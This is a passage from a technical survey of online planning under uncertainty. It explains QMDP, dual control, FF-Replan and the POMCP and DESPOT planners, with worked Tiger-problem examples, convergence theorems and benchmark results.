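Combining QMDP with some closed-loop search helps if the search is deep enough. If the search branches on the next two growls and uses QMDP only to value what follows, listening has a value 2.98 higher than waiting. The agent still waits if the search branches on only one growl.

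A similar problem arises with rollouts, the simulated runs that many planners use to estimate values at the leaves of their search tree. In *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning*, Blumenthal and Shani (2023) point out that a rollout policy that considers one simulated state at a time has limited ability to judge what information is missing. They propose simulating a set of possible states together and discarding those that conflict with each simulated observation. In their experiments, this gave much better guidance on problems that require elaborate information gathering.

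### Dual control

Control engineers met the same issue in systems whose properties are uncertain. Around 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum used the term *dual control* for control in which an input both steers the system and reveals something about how it responds. A good controller accounts for both effects. Many MPC designs account only for the first, because they estimate the state and the model, treat the estimates as exact, and repeat the process at the next step. The tube controllers of the previous section allow for uncertainty, but they take its size as given and do not plan inputs to reduce it.

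This can stop a controller from acting at all. Suppose, for example, that x_next = x + bu, where the controller measures x exactly but knows only that b is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The state starts at 1, and the cost is the sum of x² over the next two steps.

With a fixed first input u, the expected cost of the first step is ½(1 + u)² + ½(1 − u)², or 1 + u². Any nonzero input raises this cost, and a fixed sequence cannot recover the loss in the second step. An open-loop controller therefore applies no input, for a total cost of 2. The state stays at 1, which gives no information about b, so replanning gives the same answer.

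A closed-loop controller can apply u = 0.1. The state moves to 1.1 or 0.9, which reveals b, and the next input brings the state exactly to zero. The expected cost is 1.01. A smaller test input would lower the expected cost here, but if the measurements were noisy, the input would have to be large enough to distinguish its effect from the noise.

Now suppose that b is +1 with probability 0.6. The open-loop controller minimises its expected cost by choosing u = −0.2. The state moves to 0.8 or 1.2, which reveals b just as well, although the controller assigned no value to learning it. A certainty-equivalent controller uses the average value of b, 0.2, and chooses u = −5 to take the state to zero. The state instead lands at −4 or 6, which also reveals b, but the resulting cost is much higher.

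Planning as if the state estimate were exact, known as certainty equivalence, is optimal when the model is linear with known coefficients, the objective is quadratic, the noise is Gaussian and the inputs have no limits. In such a system, the inputs do not affect how accurate later estimates will be, so probing has no benefit.

### FF-Replan

Planning without branches can also go wrong when the agent sees the state perfectly and only the results of its actions are uncertain. The best-known case is FF-Replan, which won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004 despite what Yoon and colleagues call its "strawman nature".

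FF-Replan removes all the probabilities from a problem and passes the result to FF, a fast planner for problems without chance. It follows FF's plan until something unexpected happens, then calls FF again from the new state. The version that won in 2004 kept only the most likely outcome of each action. A later version turns every possible outcome into a separate action, so FF can plan on whichever outcome helps reach the goal, however improbable.

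In the competition, a server simulated the world and gave each planner up to 30 attempts at a problem within 15 minutes. Yoon and colleagues later ran the second version on the same problems. These results show where each version works:

| Problem | Source of difficulty | Successes in 30, most likely outcome only | Successes in 30, planner picks the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving with roadside assistance | A flat tire costs extra but is always repairable | 30 | 30 |
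| Driving without assistance | A flat tire with no spare at hand ends the trip | 7 | 7 |
| Air travel with unreliable steps | Each step rarely succeeds, but the agent can keep trying | 0 | 30 |
| Exploding blocks | Putting down a block can destroy something the goal requires | 3 | 5 |

In the air travel problem, the most likely result of every attempt is that nothing happens. The winning version therefore gave FF a problem with no solution. The later version assumes success and tries again after each failure, which is the right approach when failure does no damage.

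The two driving problems are almost identical. Both offer a route with spare tires and a route without any. When roadside assistance is available, ignoring the risk of a flat hardly affects whether FF-Replan reaches the goal. Without assistance, the choice of route determines whether the car can continue after a flat, and neither version of FF-Replan takes that into account. Another entrant reached the goal in all 30 attempts at this problem. On the exploding blocks, however, every planner except FF-Replan failed in all 30 attempts, so reasoning explicitly about probabilities did not guarantee success.

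The later version would also have beaten the official entrants in the 2006 competition. It succeeded in over 80% of its attempts at a new set of tire problems, which surprised Yoon and colleagues. They found that many of these problems did not require a careful choice of route, and that in others the program seemed to have avoided flat tires by luck. They attribute its strong overall results to competition problems that did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty.

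They also tried a prototype that simulated each available action, let FF-Replan continue from there several times, and chose the action with the best average outcome. This one step of genuine lookahead significantly improved the results on the 2006 exploding blocks.

### Dead ends that replanning finds too late

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, responded by asking which problems such a replanner can be expected to get wrong. In their example *climber*, which Thiébaux and Little (2008) also wrote out as a test problem, someone is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the climber calls for help, someone is certain to raise the ladder, and the climber can then get down safely. The climber can also go down without the ladder, but with a 0.4 probability of dying.

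Calling for help takes two actions and always succeeds. Climbing down unaided takes one action, and its most likely outcome is a safe arrival. Both versions of FF-Replan's simplification make the unaided climb look like a safe one-step plan, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan chooses it. The climb fails with probability 0.4. The replanner then observes the unexpected result and searches for a new plan, but none exists, as when an MPC controller loses feasibility.

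*Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), a summary of Little and Thiébaux's argument, gives three conditions for a problem on which removing the probabilities does harm:

- More than one path leads to the goal.
- The agent has some influence over which path it takes.
- Somewhere on the way to the goal, the agent can choose between actions that carry different risks of a dead end, and each of them leaves some chance of success.

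Any planner will find the safe choice if it is the only one that can reach the goal, and no planner can do better than another if every choice carries the same risk. Stacking blocks that may slip and fall on the table is not dangerous in either sense, because the agent can always pick a block up again.

*Climber* itself is a counterexample to the summary's claim that a planner without probabilities will do worse on any problem that meets the conditions. In the third simplification described in the summary, FF may choose outcomes but incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of their probability. The penalty is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, for the unaided climb and zero for the certain route by ladder, so this planner calls for help.

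Even with these costs, a planner considers only one path at a time. Suppose nobody is around to raise the ladder, but the climber has a rope. Half the time the rope reaches the ground, and otherwise it reaches a balcony with stairs. Using the rope always succeeds, but each of its two paths has a probability of only 0.5. The unaided climb has a single successful path with probability 0.6, so the planner chooses the unaided climb, which carries a 40% risk of death. To choose the rope, it would have to add the probabilities of the two rope paths.

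Hindsight optimisation can do this addition, depending on how it combines the scenarios. In *climber*, an unaided descent succeeds in 60% of sampled futures and is the shortest plan in each of them, so the voting version chooses climbing down. Averaging the success rates instead gives 100% for calling for help and 60% for climbing down. *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) reports that the hindsight planner outperformed FF-Replan on many problems, and also gives examples where the approach goes wrong. According to Geisser (2019), later competitions moved towards problems of the kind Little and Thiébaux had described.

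The three conditions concern agents that can see the state. The Tiger problem with waiting has no dead end, since the agent could start listening at any time, yet a planner that assigns no value to information gets zero reward. An agent that cannot see the state can therefore fail in a way the conditions do not cover.

### When the cheaper methods are enough

The methods that need less computation do well when useful information arrives whatever the agent does. Suppose an agent in the Tiger problem hears a growl at every step, even while it waits. An open-loop planner still assigns no value to the growls and waits at first because opening a door is too risky. But its belief now changes as it waits. Once the agent has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, opening the door on the other side has an expected reward of 6.7, and an agent that discounts future rewards slightly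 opens it immediately. No other threshold earns more reward per step in the long run, so the open-loop planner acts here as a full closed-loop planner would. Many robots are in a similar situation because their cameras and position sensors run continuously. But a robot may have to move to see around a corner, and its planner has to assign some value to that movement.

When an agent can recover from its mistakes, they do less damage, but information still has value. If the penalty for meeting the tiger were 5 instead of 100, opening a random door would yield 2.5 on average, and an open-loop planner would open one at every step. An agent that listened once before opening each door would gain 6.75 every two steps, or about 3.4 per step. The open-loop planner would give up roughly a quarter of the available reward, whereas with the original penalty and silent waiting it gives up all of it. A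 later section covers ways to bound in advance how much an agent can lose by ignoring observations.

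## POMCP: tree search from a sampled belief

A full closed-loop search has to branch on every action and every observation, and each exact belief update has to consider every state. In a problem with 10^56 states, a computer cannot even store a belief as a list of probabilities. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) presents POMCP (Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning), a planner that uses sampling to avoid full branching and exact belief updates. POMCP simulates many futures from the current belief and uses the results of earlier simulations to decide which futures to simulate next. This method is called *Monte Carlo tree search* and had already done well in the game of Go.

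POMCP plans with a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward, sampled with the correct probabilities. The planner uses only these samples, so it does not need a table of the probabilities themselves. It represents the belief as a set of sampled states, called *particles*. If the tiger is on the left in 970 of 1,000 particles, the agent's belief that it is on the left is 0.97.

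### One simulation

The search tree has a node for each history h, a sequence of actions and observations that starts with what has really happened so far. Each node stores the number of simulations that have passed through it, N(h), and the average return those simulations earned from there on, V(h). One simulation has five steps:

1. Draw a state at random from the particles at the top of the tree.
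2. Choose an action, run the simulator, and follow the branch for the observation it returns. Repeat this while the simulation stays inside the tree.
3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add one node for it.
4. Finish with a rollout under a default policy. Silver and Veness stop when the discount has reduced later rewards to 1% of their value, about 90 steps ahead for γ = 0.95.
5. Go back up the path, add 1 to each count, and update each average with the return from that point on.

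Inside the tree, POMCP picks the action with the highest value of

$$V(ha) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(ha)}}$$

where ha is the history h followed by the action a. This rule is called UCB1, for "upper confidence bound", and it comes from the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The first term favours actions that have done well. The second is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried, and an untried action always goes first. A larger constant c makes the search explore more. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, had applied UCB1 at every node of a search tree for problems with visible states, and called the result UCT.

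Each simulation uses its own hidden state, but the choice of action must not depend on that state. Simulations with the same history share a node and its averages, so within the tree they choose actions by the same rule wherever the tiger is. POMCP can therefore account for the value of listening, unlike QMDP and hindsight optimisation.

### Six simulations of the Tiger problem

Suppose a Tiger agent has heard two more growls from the left than from the right, so its belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.97. It looks two steps ahead without discounting, the UCB1 exploration constant c is 20, and the default policy always listens. We also assume that opening a door gives no observation, which keeps the tree small. The table shows one possible search. The scores are the UCB1 values just before each simulation, in the order open left, open right, listen.

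| Simulation | Scores | Sampled tiger | What happens | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All untried | Left | Open left (−100), listen (−1) | −101 |
| 2 | Two untried | Left | Open right (+10), listen (−1) | 9 |
| 3 | One untried | Left | Listen (−1), growl on the left, listen (−1) | −2 |
| 4 | −80, 30, 19 | Left | Open right (+10), listen (−1) | 9 |
| 5 | −77, 26, 22 | Right | Open right (−100), open left in the new game (+10) | −90 |
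| 6 | −76, −9, 23 | Left | Listen (−1), growl on the left, open right (+10) | 9 |

In the first three simulations, the rollout policy chooses the second action. Each of the last three reaches a node that an earlier simulation added, so the search chooses the second action as well as the first, starting with actions it has not tried at that node.

After six simulations, opening the right door has an average of −24 from three visits, and listening has 3.5 from two. The agent drops the bonus and picks the highest average, so it listens. With two steps left, this is the better choice, since listening is worth 6.6 and opening the right door is worth 5.7. But both estimates are poor. The tiger was on the right in one of the three simulations that opened the right door, and it should be there in only about 3 out of 100. The average for listening is too low because it includes simulation 3, which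 listened again when it should have opened the right door. These errors shrink as the search sends a growing share of its simulations through the better actions, and Silver and Veness could run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second.

### After the real observation

The agent now listens in the real environment. If it hears a growl on the left, the node for that history becomes the root of the tree. POMCP keeps the counts and averages for that node and those below it, and deletes the rest of the tree.

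The search also provides the new belief. Each time a simulation passes through a node, POMCP stores the simulated state there as a particle. Only simulations that produced the matching observation reach the node, so their states are samples from the updated belief, and POMCP does not have to apply Bayes' rule. To get more particles, it can draw a state from the old belief, simulate the real action, and keep the result if the simulated observation matches the real one.

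In the example, the node for a growl on the left holds two particles, both with the tiger on the left, so the agent assigns that position a probability of 1 when it should be 0.995. If the real growl comes from the right, which happens about 17% of the time, the agent has no particles, because none of the six simulations produced that growl.

### Running out of particles

Larger searches have the same problem when the real observation is unlikely. Suppose 10,000 simulations run, 60% of them pass through the chosen action, and the real observation had a probability of 2%. About 120 particles survive. A state that should have a probability of 1% then has a 30% chance of being missing from the belief. If it is the true state, later observations cannot restore it, because every later particle descends from one of the survivors.

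*Unsupervised Active Visual Search with Monte Carlo planning under Uncertain Detections* (2023) describes this fault in a robot searching for an object. Limited simulation left some locations out of the belief even though the object could still have been there. Drawing extra particles from the previous belief worsened the problem because the remaining locations were more likely to be drawn again.

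Silver and Veness call the remedy particle *reinvigoration*. In their larger problems, they altered existing particles after each real step to create new ones, adding one for every 16 simulations. In their version of Battleship, the program swapped or moved ships. In their version of Pac-Man, it moved one or two ghosts to random places and kept the result if it agreed with the last observation. The designer has to write such alterations for each problem, and checking only the last observation can let in states that earlier observations had ruled out.

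Later planners handle the belief differently. *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (2023) keeps the agent's belief separate from the particles in the search tree, so the agent's next belief does not depend on the few particles in a thinly searched branch. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) runs each simulation with a small group of particles, which gives every node a fuller belief. Even then, according to the paper, the agent may receive a real observation that no particle can explain.

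Continuous sensor readings cause a further difficulty because two simulations almost never produce exactly the same reading, so a node below the first step would usually hold a single particle. The search would then plan from that node as if the state were known, which is the assumption behind QMDP. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017) proves that one extension of POMCP to continuous problems converges to a solution that is sometimes suboptimal.

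### The convergence theorem

Silver and Veness prove that V(h) converges in probability to the best achievable value for every history that can follow the present one. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The particles at the top of the tree represent the correct belief.
- The horizon is finite.
- The exploration constant c is suitable for the size of the rewards.
- The number of simulations grows without limit.

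The proof treats each history as a state in a larger, fully observable problem. Drawing a hidden state from the belief and simulating forward produces histories with the same probabilities as in that problem. POMCP's search is therefore UCT on the larger problem, and the convergence theorem of Kocsis and Szepesvári applies. The average error shrinks in proportion to ln N(h)/N(h).

Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out a gap in that earlier theorem's proof. The proof assumes a kind of independence that does not hold in a search tree, because the returns at a node depend on choices further down, and those choices depend on earlier returns. It also needs large errors in the averages to become exponentially rare, which is unlikely even for ordinary multi-armed bandits. Shah and colleagues show that the proof fails, but they do not show that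 UCT can converge to a wrong value.

Their repair replaces the logarithm in the bonus with a power of the visit count, so that the bonus is proportional to

$$\frac{N(h)^{1/4}}{N(ha)^{1/2}}$$

For an action tried once at a node with a million visits, the square root of the logarithm of the visit count is 3.7, while the fourth root of the count is about 32. The new rule therefore returns to neglected actions much more often. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to actions with random outcomes, as long as the probabilities stay fixed.

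Kong and Indelman (2026) recently extended this repair to hidden states in *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*. They put a bonus of this type into POMCP and prove a bound that holds after any number of simulations n. In one form, the chance that the estimated value is off by more than z/√n is at most 2β/z^ξ, where β and ξ are constants. The proof assumes that every possible observation has at least some minimum probability. The constant β depends on the depth of the tree, the number of actions, and the gap between the best action and the next best, so it can be very large when two actions are almost equally good. *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2023) instead gives upper and lower bounds on the optimal value that are certain to hold whenever the search stops.

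### RockSample, Battleship and PocMan

Silver and Veness tested POMCP on three problems. In RockSample(n, k), a rover moves on an n × n grid with k rocks, some of them valuable. Its sensor indicates whether a rock is valuable, but less reliably with distance. The rover gains 10 for sampling a valuable rock and loses 10 for a worthless one. The table gives average discounted rewards with one second of planning per action. "Rollouts only" means the planner tried each action, followed it with simulated runs, and built no tree. SARSOP, an offline solver, had about 1,000 seconds to plan in advance.

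| Problem | States | Rollouts only | POMCP | SARSOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample(7, 8) | 12,544 | 9.46 | 20.71 | 21.39 |
| RockSample(11, 11) | 247,808 | 8.70 | 20.01 | 21.56 |
| RockSample(15, 15) | 7,372,800 | 7.56 | 15.32 | Could not run |

SARSOP did better on the problems it could run on, but it received a compact description of the problem's structure, while POMCP had only the simulator. With four seconds per action, POMCP matched SARSOP on the middle problem.

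Battleship has about 10^18 possible arrangements of ships on a 10 × 10 grid, and the agent learns only whether each shot hits. POMCP sank every ship more than 50 moves sooner than random play. Plain rollouts did almost as well, so the tree contributed little. The shots differ only slightly in value, and their returns vary so much that the better ones are hard to identify by search.

PocMan is a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees ghosts only in a direct line, hears them when they are close, and smells nearby food. It has about 10^56 states. POMCP scored more than 300 points on average, compared with 230 for rollouts alone.

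Both PocMan scores depend on hand-written knowledge. The designers gave each problem a list of *preferred actions*, such as moving away from visible ghosts or sampling a rock with more good readings than bad ones. Rollouts chose only from this list, and each preferred action entered the tree as if it had already been tried ten times with an excellent result. Without preferred actions, POMCP scored 260 on PocMan and rollouts alone scored 130. Adding them raised the rollout score by 100 points and the POMCP score by about 40, so POMCP without them still beat rollouts with them. The RockSample results in the table also used preferred actions. They bias the search but don't rule out any action, whereas the method in *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021), which a later section covers, can block an action.

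*DESPOT* reports a rerun of POMCP with one second per step, which scored 18.10 on RockSample(11, 11), 12.23 on RockSample(15, 15) and 294 on PocMan. It suggests that differences in settings and hardware may explain why these scores are lower than the original ones. Search contributed much of the PocMan score, since the hand-written default policy scored only 81 on its own.

### When early rewards point the wrong way

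The convergence theorem does not specify how long the search will take. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a problem in which UCT takes extraordinarily long. The agent makes up to D decisions, and at each one it can leave or continue. With D = 10, leaving at once gives a reward of 0.9, leaving at the next decision gives 0.8, and so on down to 0. Continuing all ten times gives 1. The results therefore look worse with each step towards the best outcome, until the last step.

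Let n_d be the number of simulations that have continued at least d times. Before any simulation has found the reward of 1, continuing has an average at least 1/D below the payment for leaving. UCB1 will continue only if the exploration bonus makes up the difference. With the standard bonus, this requires

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n_{d-1}}{n_d}} \ge \frac{1}{D}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_{d-1} \ge \exp\!\left(\frac{n_d}{2D^2}\right)$$

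The number of simulations needed at one decision is thus exponential in the number needed at the next. Over many decisions, the exponentials nest, giving an exponential of an exponential, and so on.

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, found an oversight in the proof. With rewards between 0 and 1, the inequality produces rapid growth only once n_d is large enough. They show that it becomes large enough, because the visit count at least doubles with each step back towards the start. The number of nested exponentials therefore still grows in proportion to D. They also derive a bound with two nested exponentials for the search in AlphaGo and its successors, if the neural network guiding the search assigns the two actions equal probability.

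A bonus with the fourth root of the visit count, the form that Shah and colleagues later used in their repair, still needs a doubly exponential number of simulations when its multiplier is 1. For D = 40, Orseau and Munos's formula gives at least 2^65,536 simulations, although a complete binary tree of that depth has only about 10^12 leaves. Coquelin and Munos offer a safer rule with a far larger bonus near the top of the tree, but it makes the search try both actions almost equally often for a time exponential in the depth, even when one is clearly better.

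Such cases may be rare in practice. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) argues that worst-case results do not explain why UCT plays Go well with a limited number of simulations. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random game trees with B moves per turn and D turns. It found the right move after roughly B^(D/2) simulations, about as many as the positions a standard exact search examined. The final result in those games is the sum of the values of the moves played, so a good early move improves the chance of a good result.

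### Bridge Crossing

The *DESPOT* paper gives a small problem on which POMCP fails for this reason. A person in the dark stands at one end of a bridge with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and knows the starting position only to within one. Each step forward or back carries a penalty of 1, except the last step off the far end, which carries none. The person can also call for rescue, which ends the attempt with a penalty of 20 plus the current position number. The person observes nothing on the way, so the best plan is a fixed sequence of up to ten forward steps.

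POMCP's default policy in this test is to call for rescue immediately. The table shows the total reward for walking forward some number of steps from position 0 and then calling, with the usual discount factor of 0.95.

| Steps forward | Then | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Call for rescue | −20.00 |
| 1 | Call for rescue | −20.95 |
| 3 | Call for rescue | −22.57 |
| 6 | Call for rescue | −24.41 |
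| 9 | Call for rescue | −25.67 |
| 10 | Off the bridge | −7.40 |

When a simulation adds a node farther along the bridge, the rollout calls for rescue from there, which gives a worse return than calling at the start. The average return for "forward" falls, and UCB1 sends more simulations to the other actions. Because the rollouts never move forward, a simulation can cross the bridge only by choosing "forward" repeatedly inside the tree, which grows by at most one node per simulation. Even after one simulation gets across, its return of −7.40 is averaged with the returns of all the failed attempts that passed through the same nodes.

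POMCP scored −20.00, which is the value of calling for rescue at the start. The optimal plan scores −7.40, and DESPOT found it using the same default policy. If the default policy had been to walk forward, POMCP's first rollout would have crossed the bridge.

Exhaustive search would also have solved the problem. There are fewer than 90,000 action sequences of up to ten steps, and Silver and Veness's program could run more simulations than that in a second. According to the *DESPOT* paper, increasing the exploration constant helps somewhat but does not remove the difficulty.

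## DESPOT: searching a fixed set of sampled scenarios

POMCP draws a new future for every simulation and uses the early results to choose where to search next, which is why it fails at Bridge Crossing. DESPOT draws a limited number of futures before each search, then looks for the policy with the best average result across them. The name stands for "determinized sparse partially observable tree". Somani, Ye, Hsu and Lee introduced the planner in 2013 in *DESPOT*, and Ye and colleagues published a longer version in 2017 with an improved search and new experiments.

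### What a scenario fixes

A *scenario* consists of a start state, drawn from the agent's belief, and a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each later step:

$$\phi = (s_0, \phi_1, \phi_2, \dots)$$

At step t the simulator uses φ_t wherever it would otherwise draw a random number of its own. The next state and the observation z_t then follow from a fixed function g of the old state, the action and that number:

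$$(s_t, z_t) = g(s_{t-1}, a_t, \phi_t)$$

Within a scenario, every sequence of actions therefore has exactly one outcome. In the Tiger problem, for example, the simulator can put the growl on the correct side whenever the random number for that step is below 0.85. In the scenario "tiger on the left, 0.31, 0.92", the first listen always gives a growl on the left, and the second always gives a misleading growl on the right. Across many scenarios, the outcomes still occur with the right probabilities.

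The planner draws K scenarios and simulates each sequence of actions in each one. The resulting histories form its search tree. Scenarios with the same actions and observations so far share a node, and a policy must choose the same action for all scenarios at that node. Hindsight optimisation plans for each scenario separately, so it lacks this restriction.

A full search tree has on the order of (|A||Z|)^D nodes at depth D, where |A| is the number of actions and |Z| the number of observations. DESPOT keeps every action branch, but K scenarios can produce at most K different observation sequences for any sequence of actions, so its tree has on the order of |A|^D × K nodes. PocMan has 4 actions and 1,024 observations, so a full tree has about 69 billion nodes at depth three, while a DESPOT with 500 scenarios has at most 32,000.

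This limit grows with search depth but not with the number of possible observations. At depth ten, the same DESPOT could have more than 500 million nodes, so the planner builds only part of the tree.

### Plans that fit the sample too well

A policy can do well in the sampled scenarios and badly in the real problem. Take the Tiger problem with waiting and a two-step horizon, where an agent with no idea where the tiger is does best to wait, for a total of 0. Listening once and then opening the door on the other side loses 7.5 on average. Now suppose that the planner draws these four scenarios:

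| Scenario | Tiger | Random number | Growl after listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0.31 | Left |
| 2 | Left | 0.74 | Left |
| 3 | Right | 0.08 | Right |
| 4 | Right | 0.62 | Right |

Every growl in this sample comes from the correct side, which happens in about half of all samples of four scenarios. Listening once and then opening the door on the side without the growl earns 9 in each scenario, so the planner estimates the policy's value at 9, even though the policy loses on average. With 1,000 scenarios, about 150 would contain a misleading growl, and the estimate would be close to −7.5.

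This fault is called *overfitting*. It gets worse when there are many possible observations, because they divide the scenarios into small groups. Ye and colleagues built a problem called Adventurer to show this. An explorer starts at one end of a row of five cells, with a treasure at the other end. Each move has a 50% chance of wrecking the vehicle, which carries a penalty of 10 and ends the attempt. At every step, a sensor reports the treasure's value and is correct 70% of the time. The best policy is to stay put. If the treasure is worth between 101 and 150, driving all the way to it loses about 2.7 on average.

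When the treasure had only two possible values, staying was the best action in all 1,000 trees with 500 scenarios, but with 50 possible values, moving was best in about half of the trees. After a first move, about 250 of the 500 scenarios still have a working vehicle, and the 50 possible readings divide them into groups of about five. Each vehicle has a one in eight chance of surviving the remaining three moves, so in about half of the groups none of the five survives, and the planner chooses to stop. In the other groups, the value of the treasure outweighs the losses from the wrecks, so the planner chooses to continue.

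The resulting policy appears to predict the vehicle's breakdowns, although the readings contain no information about them. This false foresight adds about 2.4 to the estimated value of the first move, almost enough to hide the real loss. In the extreme case, each scenario produces its own observation, so every node below the first action holds a single scenario. From that point on, the search plans with the whole future given, as hindsight optimisation does. Cameras and laser range finders can easily produce a different reading for every scenario.

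### A penalty on the size of the policy

DESPOT's remedy is to maximise

$$\hat V_\pi(b_0) - \lambda\,|\pi|$$

where the first term is the average reward of policy π in the sampled scenarios, starting from the present belief b₀. The size |π| is the number of decision points in the policy's tree, and λ is the penalty for each of them. Statisticians call such a penalty *regularisation*. Wherever the tree ends, the agent follows a simple default policy, which adds nothing to the size.

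In the four Tiger scenarios, the losing policy has three decision points: the initial listen and a choice of door after each growl. Its score is 9 − 3λ. If the default policy is to wait, waiting is the best choice for any λ above 3.

The planner keeps a decision point only if its gain over the default policy outweighs the penalty λ, after the gain is discounted for delay and weighted by the fraction of scenarios that reach that point. In PocMan, the planner used 100 scenarios and λ = 0.1. If only one scenario reaches a decision ten steps ahead, the gain counts for 1% × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of its full size. The decision must then improve on the default policy by about 17 points, which is more than a food pellet is worth. If 50 scenarios reach the same point, an improvement of 0.33 points is enough.

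In Adventurer with 50 values, the agent averaged −6.06 without a penalty. With the penalty, it stayed where it was and scored 0, the best possible result.

### The anytime search

The search keeps two bounds at each node, one above and one below the best penalised score available there. It starts with a single node for the present belief and repeats these steps:

1. From the top of the tree, follow the action with the highest upper bound.
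2. Among the observations that the scenarios produce after that action, follow the one that leaves the most uncertainty about the value. Repeat steps 1 and 2 down to the edge of the tree.
3. Add a node for each action and each observation that the scenarios at the edge produce. Simulate the default policy to get a lower bound for each new node, and solve an easier problem, such as one with visible states, to get an upper bound.
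4. Use the new bounds to update those on the path back to the top.

In step 2, the planner measures uncertainty by how far the gap between a node's bounds exceeds a target. If b′ is the node and b₀ the top of the tree, this excess is

$$E(b') = \epsilon(b') - \frac{|\Phi_{b'}|}{K}\,\xi\,\epsilon(b_0)$$

Here ε is the gap at a node, |Φ_b′| is the number of scenarios that reach b′, and ξ is a constant, set to 0.95 in the experiments. The goal of each pass is to shrink the gap at the root to ξ times its current size, and each node's target is its share of that reduced gap. The pass ends early if no observation has a positive excess.

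The planner also prunes branches whose penalty is at least as large as their possible gain. It considers the most that any policy could gain over the default from some earlier node. If that gain is no larger than the penalty for all the decision points between that node and the current one, the planner stops at the current node and uses the default policy.

The search can stop at any time. The agent then takes the action with the highest lower bound, or the default policy's action if that scores higher. Unlike POMCP, DESPOT updates its belief with a particle filter separate from the search tree, and it draws new scenarios for the next search.

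An upper bound stays high until the search finds evidence that lowers it. In Bridge Crossing, a poor rollout from the middle of the bridge does not lower the upper bound for walking forward, so the search continues to the far end.

When time runs out, the penalised score of DESPOT's policy falls short of the best in the full tree by at most the gap remaining at the top. If the upper bounds are too low by up to δ, the shortfall grows by at most δ. The planner can therefore calculate the most that further searching could gain, but only for the scenarios it drew. In the four-scenario Tiger example, a completed search would have a gap of zero and could still return the losing policy. The 2013 search had a weaker guarantee because it applied the size penalty only after building the tree, so it did not always converge to the best penalised policy.

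### How many scenarios are enough

The main theorem in *DESPOT* compares the planner's result with any other policy π, which may be the best one possible. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and that the planner finds the policy π̂ with the best penalised score in a tree of depth D, with a specific λ that the theorem prescribes. Write M for the largest possible total reward, R_max/(1 − γ). Then, for any constants α and τ between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − τ:

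$$(1+\alpha)\,V_{\hat\pi}(b_0) \ge (1-\alpha)\,V_\pi(b_0) - M\,\big[\,C + (1-\alpha)\,F\,\big]$$

The two error terms are

$$C = \frac{|\pi|\ln(KD|A||Z|) + \ln(8/\tau)}{\alpha K}, \qquad F = \gamma^D + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\tau)}{K}}$$

The term C is the cost of choosing among many policies on the basis of K scenarios. In F, the square root covers the error in estimating the value of π itself, and γ^D covers the rewards beyond the depth of the tree. C matters most, because it contains the size of π. To keep it small, the number of scenarios has to grow roughly in proportion to

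$$|\pi|\,\ln\big(|\pi||A||Z|\big)$$

The required number of scenarios grows little when the number of possible observations doubles, since |Z| appears only inside the logarithm, but doubling the size of the policy more than doubles it. If every good policy is large, the number can grow exponentially with the depth.

Although DESPOT never outputs a policy, this theorem guarantees good performance only when a compact good policy exists. A policy is compact if its tree has few decision points, which is a stricter requirement than having a short description. For example, the one-sentence Tiger rule of waiting for a lead of two growls produces a tree with 457 decision points over ten steps, even if opening a door gives no observation.

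A good default policy can make the tree smaller. If the default were the Tiger rule itself, the best tree would need no decision points. The designer's knowledge can therefore replace some of the sampling, and the strength of the guarantee depends partly on the hand-written default policy.

The theorem is too loose to be useful for choosing the number of scenarios. With PocMan's 100 scenarios and depth limit of 90, at 95% confidence, the right-hand side is negative for every α, even if π contains only one decision. No policy can earn less than zero under the theorem's assumptions, so the guarantee is uninformative. For a policy with ten decisions, guaranteeing a loss below a tenth of the largest possible total would take around 300,000 scenarios. The experiments show that far fewer can work well.

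The bound also assumes that the agent follows the tree to the end and switches permanently to the default policy if it meets an observation that no scenario produced. In practice, the agent takes one action and searches again. The next section covers how the errors of successive searches add up.

### Results at one second per step

Ye and colleagues compared DESPOT with POMCP and the offline solver SARSOP. Each online planner had exactly one second to choose an action. DESPOT used 500 scenarios, except in PocMan, where it used 100 to stay within the time limit. In Tag, a robot chases a target that runs away, and can see it only when both are in the same cell. Laser Tag adds obstacles, and the robot doesn't know its own position, so it has to work it out from eight noisy distance readings.

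| Problem | Possible observations | SARSOP | POMCP | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 30 | −6.03 | −7.14 | −6.23 |
| Laser Tag | About 1.5 million | Could not run | −19.58 | −8.45 |
| RockSample(7, 8) | 3 | 21.47 | 16.80 | 20.93 |
| RockSample(11, 11) | 3 | 21.56 | 18.10 | 21.75 |
| RockSample(15, 15) | 3 | Could not run | 12.23 | 18.64 |
| PocMan | 1,024 | Could not run | 294.16 | 317.78 |

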